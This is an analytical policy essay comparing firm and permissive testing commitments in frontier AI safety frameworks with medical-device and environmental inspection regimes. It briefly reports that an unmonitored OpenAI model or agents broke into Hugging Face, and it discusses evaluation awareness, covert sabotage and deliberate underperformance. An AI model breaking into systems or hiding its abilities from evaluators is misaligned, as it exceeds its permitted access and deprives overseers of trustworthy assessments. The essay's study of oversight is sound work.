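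Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* says that Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate". "Required" matters because Google has signed the Code, which normally requires external evaluators. Where external involvement isn't required, Google decides whether it is appropriate.

The framework that xAI published in August 2025 is weaker than its February draft. In the draft, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. The final version also replaces "would" with "may" in several other places and drops the draft's specific capability thresholds.

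Even a firm commitment can fail if it depends on the company's own estimate of a model's abilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models above a set capability level, and this takes roughly 20% extra computing. A testing clause can fail in the same way if it requires thorough testing only once a model looks dangerous, because a developer that has tested the model superficially may never see the danger.

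Some companies now keep a separate document for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach and says it includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. If the duty applies only to the legal document, a company could commit only to the minimum there and make its more ambitious promises in other documents, where no regulator can enforce them.

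### How Anthropic moved away from fixed tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was close to a rule of the form "the developer shall run the named test". It specified evaluations in advance and required a round of testing every three months. It also set numerical requirements for the method, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a scaled-up model became dangerous.

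In October 2024 Anthropic replaced most of this. It now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, rather than show that the model passed set tests. The testing interval became six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale). Testers had to match the elicitation effort they would expect from an adversary, rather than work to a fixed budget.

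Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also said the three-month interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". This is unusually direct testimony from a frontier developer that a mandatory clause made its testing less thorough. However, Anthropic blamed the deadline and the prescribed method, and it kept the duty to test.

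Anthropic's policy page (2026) also includes a 2024 review of how well the company had followed the first version. Anthropic had finished its then-latest evaluations three days late, and says the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where the model makes several attempts and testers count the best one. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no method to predict it confidently. The company judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

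The review supports both sides of the argument about wording. A precise rule evidently did not guarantee competent elicitation, and a strict deadline may have made elicitation worse. But the lapses were easy to identify because the rule was precise. A three-day delay would not clearly breach a rule that required evaluation "as appropriate". Anthropic also had an interest in a more flexible policy, and it could have dealt with rushed testing by hiring more testers.

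Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, shows that "may" can also create something like a duty. It said that Anthropic "may deploy or store a model" if either of two conditions held. The model's capabilities had to be sufficiently far from the thresholds, or Anthropic had to have implemented stronger safeguards and carried out a follow-up assessment. Since Anthropic could not show that it met either condition without evaluating the model, this "may" made evaluation a precondition for release. (If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk promptly in the meantime.)

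Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy loosened the connection between test results and release. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model until its safety case is strong enough, but only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. It can still choose to pause at other times. Anthropic now uses test results mainly in Risk Reports, which do not accompany every release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

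The SaferAI study notes that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, but credits the company with explaining its reasons at length. The study's general objection to flexible frameworks still applies: outsiders cannot easily predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Anthropic partly agrees, conceding that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It wants third parties to eventually decide whether assessments are adequate.

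Later revisions in 2026 added firm duties about outside scrutiny. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report. The policy has moved from prescribing tests towards prescribing an argument that others can check. This resembles a mandatory clause with an open aim, except that Anthropic must publish an analysis rather than do any particular amount of testing.

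### Dropping a risk and redefining a threshold

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework reduced the number of risks the company tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the category did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm.

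The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. The old framework set the critical level at the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest, which is hard to dismiss as minor. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version had a more sensible structure and was much better on misalignment during internal use, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

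OpenAI dropped large-scale manipulation from its own list of risks, but still has to assess it because it is one of the four risks named in the Code of Practice. A company cannot remove a risk from the Code with a blog post, as it can from its own list. A mandatory list written by someone else therefore has a clear advantage in coverage. It may not ensure equally thorough testing, because OpenAI might give more effort to the risks it chose for itself.

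Google's revisions show how hard it can be to agree on whether wording has become weaker. Google DeepMind (2025) said that version 3.0 "sharpened" the definitions of its thresholds to identify the most critical threats, but SaferAI concluded that the definitions had become less precise. Version 2.0 had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example by a factor of two compared with 2020–2024, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Version 2.0 had also promised that red-teaming "will" update the case for a model's safety, while version 3.0 said that the company "may" update the case if it deemed this necessary. Google may well have had good reasons to narrow its focus, but the changes SaferAI cited make it harder to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

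### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's study compares in detail what companies promised in their frameworks in 2025. Its researchers scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

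Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%, the lowest. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved considerably by copying their competitors. These scores predate several revisions, including Anthropic's rewrite.

The scores most relevant to testing were uneven:

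- **Elicitation:** OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its methods bring out a model's abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. Five companies scored zero.
- **Frequency:** Anthropic scored 100% for committing to test at set intervals of both time and computing. Seven companies scored 10% or less.
- **Unknown risks:** Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for risks outside their existing categories, and none scored above 10%.
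- **Outside vetting:** No company scored above 25% for having third parties vet, or contribute to, its protocols for capability tests.

SaferAI found that companies generally decided for themselves whether to involve third parties. It called third-party involvement "often discretionary" in protocols for monitoring safeguards, where third parties mostly checked security measures. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting third parties repeat capability tests, but those arrangements were also discretionary. All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since promised that reviewers of its Risk Reports can publish criticism freely, except for confidential information, but this promise does not cover tests of its models.

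The low scores for unknown risks are striking because OpenAI had committed to a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk in an early version of its framework. It also acknowledged there that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The Code therefore requires open-ended testing that signatories' own frameworks largely failed to promise.

The study measures wording, not testing, and the researchers acknowledge that a company could score well with poor tests or poorly with excellent ones. They deliberately scored "may" lower than "will", so the results cannot show that permissive wording leads to less testing. SaferAI helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its framework. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

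### What the companies report

A company's reports give some evidence of whether its testing followed its promises. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The table compares these and two older reports with the related clauses.

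| Clause | Wording | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic assesses at least four named dangers | Firm: "will" | The August 2026 Risk Report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists evaluation awareness as a limitation |
| Anthropic tests every three months (2023 version) | Firm, with a deadline | Anthropic reported testing three days late, with some basic elicitation missing, and gave reasons |
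| Google involves external parties | Permissive: "where required or appropriate" | Google reported independent external testing, including for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| OpenAI has third parties evaluate safeguards | Permissive: if it deems this necessary and good testing is available | OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations |
| xAI shares its evaluation results | Firm | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card |

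Both permissive clauses in the table preceded substantial outside involvement, while one of the firm clauses preceded none of the promised reporting. But Google and OpenAI have both signed the Code, so the permissive clauses were not their only commitments. OpenAI also made its announcement four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, while the European Commission was asking it about external evaluation. The company may have invited outsiders because regulators and the public expected it to, and the wording of its framework may have made little difference.

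Anthropic's row on the four dangers offers more support for firm wording. The company promised to analyse AI systems that could sabotage important work, and its report does so at length. Deception is central to that analysis, since a model with strong covert abilities could hide sabotage from the people checking it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. However, length is a poor measure of depth, since sixty pages may contain many original experiments or a long argument based on a few.

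Google's report includes sections on elicitation, evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Its general section on elicitation is about a page long, compared with about five pages on whether the model has reached the critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The report also assesses the model against Tracked Capability Levels, which Google had added to its framework six months earlier. This suggests that adding a level to a framework can lead to a new assessment, though Google may have planned the assessment first and changed the framework to match.

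In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that the model met that level, according to its *Path to Astra*. Because a critical rating requires stronger safeguards, the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to resolve its uncertainty. A named threshold can evidently encourage deeper testing even where the framework does not specify which follow-up tests to run.

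A company can also do demanding work without a binding commitment. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Its policy describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, based on a comparison of an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a clear standard of success, which most permissive clauses lack. Anthropic also chose a goal that it was already moderately confident it could achieve.

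Companies often barely explain why they leave out a risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% in SaferAI's study for explaining their exclusions. Cohere was unusually explicit, excluding risks such as AI autonomy because it considered the research on them immature. Immature research could justify cautious conclusions about autonomy, but it is a weak reason not to test for it, since testing is one way to improve the research.

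### Does firm wording lead to more testing?

Companies that write firm commitments might test more even without them. Anthropic and OpenAI have large safety teams and received the highest scores for their frameworks. Their staff may write detailed policies because they already know how to run the tests. Weaker wording at a smaller company might reflect a lack of money or expertise.

Other rankings suggest that a company's wording and practice can differ. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that covers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which used 33 indicators in six domains, also rated Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI attributes the difference to its narrow focus on explicit commitments, where Google's discretionary phrasing lost it points. The broader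 rankings include safety research and model cards. They do not directly measure how deeply companies test, but they are a good reason not to infer that from a framework's score.

A company's practice can also shape the wording of its commitments. The draft of xAI's framework contained capability thresholds, and according to SaferAI, Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks when it was released in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, had no such thresholds. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But anyone who compared the framework with xAI's reporting after August would find both weak, and could easily be wrong about which came first.

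Comparing one company's testing before and after a change in wording gives better evidence than comparing different companies, because staff, budget and culture vary less within a company. A researcher could count the persuasion tests in OpenAI's system cards before and after April 2025, or compare the elicitation in Anthropic's evaluations before and after October 2024. But models were also becoming more capable and testing methods were improving, so some changes would have happened whatever the wording.

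Reports also cover only part of the testing that companies do. xAI may have tested Grok 4 thoroughly without publishing a model card. SaferAI found that Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but did not commit to it in its framework. SaferAI could not tell whether the company had stopped doing it or had left it out of the framework. Requiring companies to publish results would make their tests more visible even if they ran no more of them. A longer system card after a new rule is therefore weak evidence of deeper testing unless it also shows more time, better access or more thorough elicitation.

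## What happened in other fields when a power to test became a duty?

Other industries offer before-and-after comparisons that AI testing is too new to provide. The EU used to allow inspectors to visit medical-device factories unannounced, and began requiring such visits after a scandal over breast implants. Some changes to US environmental law replaced agency discretion with fixed lists, and others did the reverse. Factories and pollutants have little in common with AI models, so these cases are better evidence of how inspectors and agencies respond to wording than of how well any particular test works.

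### How a manufacturer hid industrial silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Under EU law, a notified body had to check PIP's quality system before it could sell the implants in the EU. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national governments have designated to check products or manufacturers. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

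Directive 93/42/EEC, which governed these checks, contained both mandatory and permissive clauses. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, quotes the important ones. A notified body "must" audit the manufacturer's quality system, visit its premises and then inspect periodically. It "may pay unannounced visits", during which it "may, where necessary, carry out or ask for tests". Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

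Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, report that PIP's managers decided around 2000 to save money by filling some implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after an unusually high number of implants ruptured. By then, up to 400,000 women may have received PIP implants. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) says the fraud went undetected for so long because nobody had tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits.

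TÜV Rheinland might not have caught PIP even if it had used its optional powers. Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. But according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books and falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought enough medical silicone.

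Testing the implants was more promising, but PIP used industrial silicone in only some of them, at random. A laboratory that tested five random implants would have missed the fraud about 3% of the time if half of all the implants contained industrial silicone, and 59% of the time if only one in ten did. A surprise visit would also have given PIP less time to hide its materials. A notified body that used all these powers seriously would probably have found the fraud years earlier, but one that tested a few implants once could easily have missed it.

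### The *Schmitt* judgment

Schmitt received her implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. Because PIP was insolvent, she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. A German appeal court rejected her claim, partly because it considered regular, announced visits enough unless something suggested improper production. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

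The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records, but that they must take all necessary steps if evidence indicates that a device may not comply with the directive. Several parties had argued that the inspections, examinations and record checks were all optional. The court disagreed because a notified body also had to decide whether a manufacturer's certificate could remain valid, and that duty would be "a dead letter" if the body could ignore evidence of a problem.

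The House of Lords had applied a narrower test in *Julius*, looking for someone with a legal right to have the power exercised. The Court of Justice found a duty to act without finding that the directive gave patients a right to compensation, a question it left to national law. It based the duty instead on the notified body's other duties, which would have been pointless if the body never had to use its powers.

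The ruling does little to expose fraud that leaves no visible evidence. TÜV Rheinland had to act on signs of a fault, but it had no general duty to use the methods most likely to reveal one. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how, without unannounced inspections, it could have learned of the fraud except from public information. In June 2017 the German court ruled against Schmitt because her evidence did not show that TÜV Rheinland knew or should have known about PIP's fraud before she received her implants.

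French courts disagreed about the same inspections, which suggests that a duty that depends on evidence leaves a lot of room for argument about what counts as evidence. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to more than 1,500 women. It reasoned that the company should have used its powers more effectively and reacted to US regulators' 2000 findings about PIP. An appeal court reversed this decision in 2015 and considered the American findings irrelevant. The Toulon court held the company liable again in January 2017, in a case with over 20,000 claimants, and TÜV Rheinland appealed.

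### From "may" to "should" to "shall"

The EU tightened the wording in two steps. The first was the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013), under which notified bodies "should" visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every third year, and more often if its devices were high-risk or there was reason to suspect a fault. A visit should last at least a day and involve at least two auditors, who should check a recently made sample and look closely at two critical processes.

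The Recommendation stated that it created no new rights or obligations. But it asked EU countries, when deciding whether to renew or withdraw a notified body's designation, to consider whether that body was ready to make unannounced audits. A notified body that ignored the Recommendation therefore risked losing its business. Some regulators went further. The UK regulator has required audits in line with the Recommendation since the first half of 2014, according to *How do unannounced audits affect my company?* by the British notified body BSI.

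The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, replaced the directive and made unannounced audits a legal duty. It took effect in May 2021, with long transition periods for existing devices.

| | Directive 93/42/EEC | 2013 Recommendation | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unannounced visits** | "may" | "should", at least every third year | "shall", at least every five years |
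| **Product tests at those visits** | "may, where necessary" | "should" check a sample, and test it if necessary | "shall" test an adequate sample from production or the market |
| **Comparing materials bought with products made** | No general duty to examine business records | "should", especially where a manufacturer might switch materials | "shall", where appropriate, for the highest-risk devices |

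The new duties match what Schmitt had said TÜV Rheinland should have done. The Regulation uses a stronger verb than the Recommendation but requires surprise visits less often, at least once every five years instead of every three. It sets no minimum length for the visit and no minimum number of auditors.

Elsewhere the Regulation keeps a qualifier that softens "shall". At routine visits, a notified body "shall, where necessary, carry out or ask for tests". The directive had said "may, where necessary" about tests during unannounced visits. In both cases the notified body judges what is necessary. Before it certifies a high-risk device, the notified body must now either run adequate physical or laboratory tests or ask the manufacturer to run them. A test is much less useful if a dishonest manufacturer runs it.

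### Did unannounced visits become more common?

Before the Recommendation, notified bodies seldom or never used their power to carry out unannounced audits. In its 2014 review, the European Commission says in one place that they had never used it and in another that "in most cases" the audits did not take place. Teams of European and national officials assessed 22 notified bodies between February 2013 and February 2014. Only five had carried out any unannounced audits, though 14 of the other 17 had provided for them in their contracts, general terms or certificates.

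Those 14 are the clearest evidence in this case that a permissive clause can go unused. They already had the legal power, and their customers had formally accepted it, so lack of authority was not the reason they didn't use it.

Practice was changing by April 2014. At meetings that month, 41 of 42 notified bodies said national authorities had asked them to take account of the Recommendation. Most were launching trials or had already carried out real audits. In a June press release, republished by EU Reporter as *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, the Commission admitted there was still no reliable information on how many unannounced audits had taken place or what effect they had.

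Nobody appears to have published a count of unannounced audits before and after the Regulation. The closest available figure is an estimate in the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), which assumes 20,555 certificate holders. If each received one unannounced audit every five years, notified bodies would carry out about 4,100 a year. Full compliance would require this many audits, but the actual number could be lower or higher.

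The same estimate, based partly on industry data, assumes that an unannounced audit takes one auditor one day at a small company and two auditors two days at a large one. The Commission's Recommendation had called for at least two auditors for at least a day. If the assumption is realistic, small companies get about half the recommended minimum effort, even though the visits are now compulsory.

Some evidence suggests that the audits have consequences. Members of Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* lists unsatisfactory unannounced audits among the reasons, but doesn't count them separately from other reasons, such as companies closing or changing their notified body.

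### What else changed after the scandal

The move from almost no unannounced audits to fairly widespread ones began under the Recommendation, years before the legal duty applied, so it is hard to credit the word "shall" for the change. The scandal was probably a strong reason for notified bodies to change, since patients were suing TÜV Rheinland and any other notified body could imagine being sued next.

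Governments had also begun to supervise notified bodies much more closely. The joint assessments found between 5 and 20 failures to meet requirements at every notified body they examined, and one body lost its designation. At another, officials checked 689 certificates, of which 45 were suspended and 18 withdrawn, according to EU Reporter. The assessments began as a voluntary pilot but, according to European Commission guidance, became mandatory under a separate 2013 regulation. A notified body that started making surprise visits in 2014 may have been responding to this closer supervision more than to any wording about visits.

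Money also complicates the comparison. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, so a body that made surprise visits when its competitors didn't might have lost customers. A duty on all of them removes this disadvantage, which is a good argument for "shall" in any market where developers choose their own evaluators. To deal with the cost, the Recommendation asked for contracts under which manufacturers would pay for unannounced audits. But a duty to audit doesn't ensure that there are enough inspectors. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says that the Regulation's stricter requirements, together with notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' poor preparation, risked causing shortages of medical devices. Team-NB reported that its members' own assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025.

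In December 2025, the Commission proposed removing the fixed minimum. Notified bodies would instead make unannounced audits "for cause", for example after reports of incidents or signs that a manufacturer was not complying. The Commission argues that surprise visits on a fixed schedule add little for companies with a good record, and estimates that halving the number of these visits would save about €63 million a year. Inspectors could then spend more time on manufacturers that raise concerns.

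This would bring the law close to the *Schmitt* judgment again, with the same weakness. PIP had certificates and falsified records, and doctors had reported only a limited number of ruptures to the authorities. The EU now collects more safety data after devices go on sale, so a similar fraud might produce warnings sooner, but surprise visits are most useful when there are no warnings. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the proposal would also let the Commission set out how notified bodies conduct unannounced audits and sample tests. Detailed rules could make the remaining audits more thorough.

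The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would create safety gaps by reducing the number of independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, though this doesn't make the warning wrong.

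### The same choice in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification. Under one of the procedures, set out in Annex VII, a notified body may ask the provider for further evidence or tests before certification, and must run its own tests, "as appropriate", if the provider's don't satisfy it.

After certification, the notified body must audit the provider periodically. During those audits, it "may carry out additional tests of the AI systems" it has certified. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits and doesn't require any to be unannounced. The EU adopted the "may" wording in 2024, seven years after replacing similar wording for medical devices.

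The PIP case suggests that notified bodies may rarely use this option, especially if their customers would rather they didn't. A provider could also deploy a system that differs from the one it submitted for certification, much as PIP switched silicone. Testing the deployed system would be the obvious way to find out, but the clause makes this optional. However, testing software remotely is often easier than visiting a factory, so additional tests might cost less and happen more often.

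Annex VII doesn't cover frontier models as such, which fall under the separate rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Office's power under Article 92 is similarly optional, but the Office is a public authority and doesn't depend on fees from developers who could take their business elsewhere.

### Fixed lists in US environmental law

The US Congress has sometimes specified what an agency must regulate instead of leaving the choice to the agency. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide which hazardous air pollutants to list. Over the next twenty years, the EPA listed only eight and set standards for seven. In 1990 Congress wrote 189 pollutants into the law and required the EPA to set standards for the industries that emitted them. The EPA missed many of its deadlines, but it had set standards for most major industries by the mid-2000s.

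The list was probably a major cause of this huge increase in coverage, but Congress also changed the task. Under the 1970 law, once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had to set a standard that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". For a substance that can cause cancer at any dose, a strict reading could have meant closing factories, so the EPA had a strong reason not to list it. The 1990 law based the first round of standards on what the cleanest existing plants had achieved, which was much easier to determine and defend.

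The same could happen with AI. If a rule said that an evaluator "may" test for deception, but any sign of it would automatically block a model's release, the evaluator might be reluctant to run the test. A milder consequence, such as a duty to investigate further, could lead to more testing even if the rule still said "may."

Congress took an even stricter approach with drinking water in 1986, when it ordered the EPA to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and then another 25 every three years. Water suppliers generally have to test for the contaminants the EPA regulates, so the quota would have kept adding to each supplier's tests, including those of small towns with little money. The EPA fell behind, and critics objected that the quota made the agency regulate a fixed number of contaminants whether or not each was a serious risk.

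In 1996 Congress abolished the quota. Every five years, the EPA must now decide whether to regulate each of at least five contaminants, but it can decide against all of them. In its first two rounds, in 2003 and 2008, it considered 20 contaminants and chose to regulate none. It first set a limit for a new contaminant through this process in 2024, when it regulated several PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

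The EPA may have been right about many of those 20, since it could regulate a contaminant only if doing so offered a meaningful opportunity to reduce health risks. Still, the contrast suggests that a duty to consider a risk leads to much less action than a duty to address it. An AI developer required to "consider" five new risks a year could give good reasons for not testing any of them. But one required to add 25 tests every three years would probably end up with many shallow or irrelevant ones.

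Even a law that uses "shall" can produce very little testing. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA "shall" require manufacturers to test a chemical, but only after it found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities with substantial releases or human exposure. The EPA then had to issue a formal rule, which could take years.

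The first finding was especially hard to make because the EPA often needed test data to show that a chemical might be risky enough to test. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Companies also tested some chemicals voluntarily. In 2016 Congress made testing easier to require by letting the EPA issue orders instead of rules and, for some purposes, skip the finding about risk.

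The verb in the 1976 law was stricter than the one in the clause that let TÜV Rheinland visit PIP unannounced, but the required findings made the law nearly as weak in practice. A rule that an AI regulator "shall" test any model that may be dangerous would have the same problem if the regulator first had to prove the danger without access to the model.

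## Do inspectors find more when they choose where to look?

Inspectors who can choose where to look can use what they know about likely faults, but they can also neglect places they wrongly think are safe. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. The rules prescribed how often the Board should inspect each plant, but it was short of staff. In the year before researchers began working with it in 2009, it had inspected about 40% of the plants in their sample less often than prescribed. The researchers helped it get closer to the minimum, on the condition that it couldn't choose which plants got the extra inspections.

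### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 960 plants into treatment and control groups of 480 each. Plants in both groups had averaged about 1.2 inspections in the previous year, and nearly half of them made textiles. Extra inspections, assigned at random, roughly doubled the treatment group's inspection rate. An independent survey then measured pollution at 791 plants and did not share the readings with the Board. Most of the other plants had closed, and treated plants were no more likely than control plants to drop out.

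Treated plants were twice as likely to be cited for breaking the rules but no more likely to be penalized, and their compliance hardly improved. According to the team's *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), about 61% of pollution readings in the control group were within the legal limit, and the extra inspections raised that share by less than 4 percentage points. The share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit barely changed. The extra inspections therefore mainly moved some plants from slightly above the limit to slightly below it.

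*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, explains why. The random visits found many more plants that exceeded the limit by a small multiple, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit. The Board already knew about most of the worst polluters and visited them often. Since it penalised only extreme violations, an extra visit to an average plant was unlikely to lead to a penalty.

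The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from, and the team found no sign that they treated the two groups differently when the findings were the same. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that officials took the random inspections less seriously.

Shortly before the survey, the Board also sent some plants a letter reminding them that they had to meet the emission limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, evidently because the plants already knew the rules.

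The Board could be persistent once it found a serious problem. In one case, it inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the Board again ordered it to close. The plant then changed its production process, and the Board withdrew the order in June. Under a rule that counts inspections, these four visits would count the same as routine visits to four clean plants.

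### How the model reaches the threefold figure

Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the Board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They did not observe this directly, because no group in the experiment received extra inspections that the Board could direct as it liked. The figure comes from a model, which they built in several steps:

1. **The cost of getting caught.** The team linked the Board's inspection reports, warnings and closure orders to each plant's responses. New equipment cost $17,000 on average. The plants' willingness to pay for it, rather than risk further action, indicates how costly they expected penalties to be.
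2. **The plant's decision.** Most plants already had the required equipment but had to pay to run it. In the model, a plant runs it if *c* < *I* × (*V*<sub>off</sub> − *V*<sub>on</sub>). Here *c* is the running cost, *I* is the number of inspections the plant expects, and *V* is the expected cost of penalties from each inspection with the equipment off or on.
3. **The effect on pollution.** The team used the random increase in inspections to estimate how much running the equipment helps. It cuts a plant's pollution roughly in half.
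4. **The Board's knowledge.** The model divides the remaining differences in pollution between plants into a part the Board can observe and a part it can't. Only the observable part can influence where it sends inspectors, so the team could estimate its size from how closely inspections followed pollution.
5. **The comparison.** With these estimates, the team simulated how much pollution plants would cut under the Board's choices and under random assignment, keeping the number of inspections the same.

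The choice of plant matters a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that running the equipment costs $4,000 a year. A very dirty plant might save $3,000 in expected penalties per inspection by running it, so two inspections a year would make running it worthwhile. A plant just over the limit might save only $200 per inspection, so even ten inspections a year would not be enough. Running the equipment also cuts more pollution at the dirtier plant, because it removes a proportion of what the plant emits.

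The Board knows little about how pollution differs between plants. The standard deviation of the differences it can observe is 0.111, compared with 0.866 for those it can't. The observable part therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance that remains after the model allows for such things as the plant's region. The Board's limited knowledge is less surprising given that it gathers information through a couple of spot checks a year, each lasting about half an hour.

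Some evidence from outside the model suggests that the Board's judgement is informative. In the year after the survey, control plants with readings at least five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than compliant plants with similar characteristics, against an average of 1.4. The Board had never seen the survey readings, and the relationship remained after the team accounted for the Board's own recent readings. Its staff apparently knew things that their measurements didn't capture, perhaps from complaints or site visits.

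The threefold figure still depends on assuming that the Board directs its inspections to cut pollution as much as possible, and that plants correctly anticipate how often it will visit and what it will do. It also depends on assuming that the Board doesn't use past readings to choose its next targets. The case for this last assumption rests partly on the finding that those readings did little to predict later inspections. If officials sometimes chose plants because they were easy to reach or likely to pay a bribe, the model's estimate of what their discretion achieves could be wrong.

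The figure also compares the average inspection chosen by the Board with one added at random, according to the team's *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. An extra inspection that the Board could direct would probably achieve less than its average one, because the Board already visits the most obvious targets. The researchers predict that extra inspections under the Board's control would have worked better than the random ones, but not necessarily three times better.

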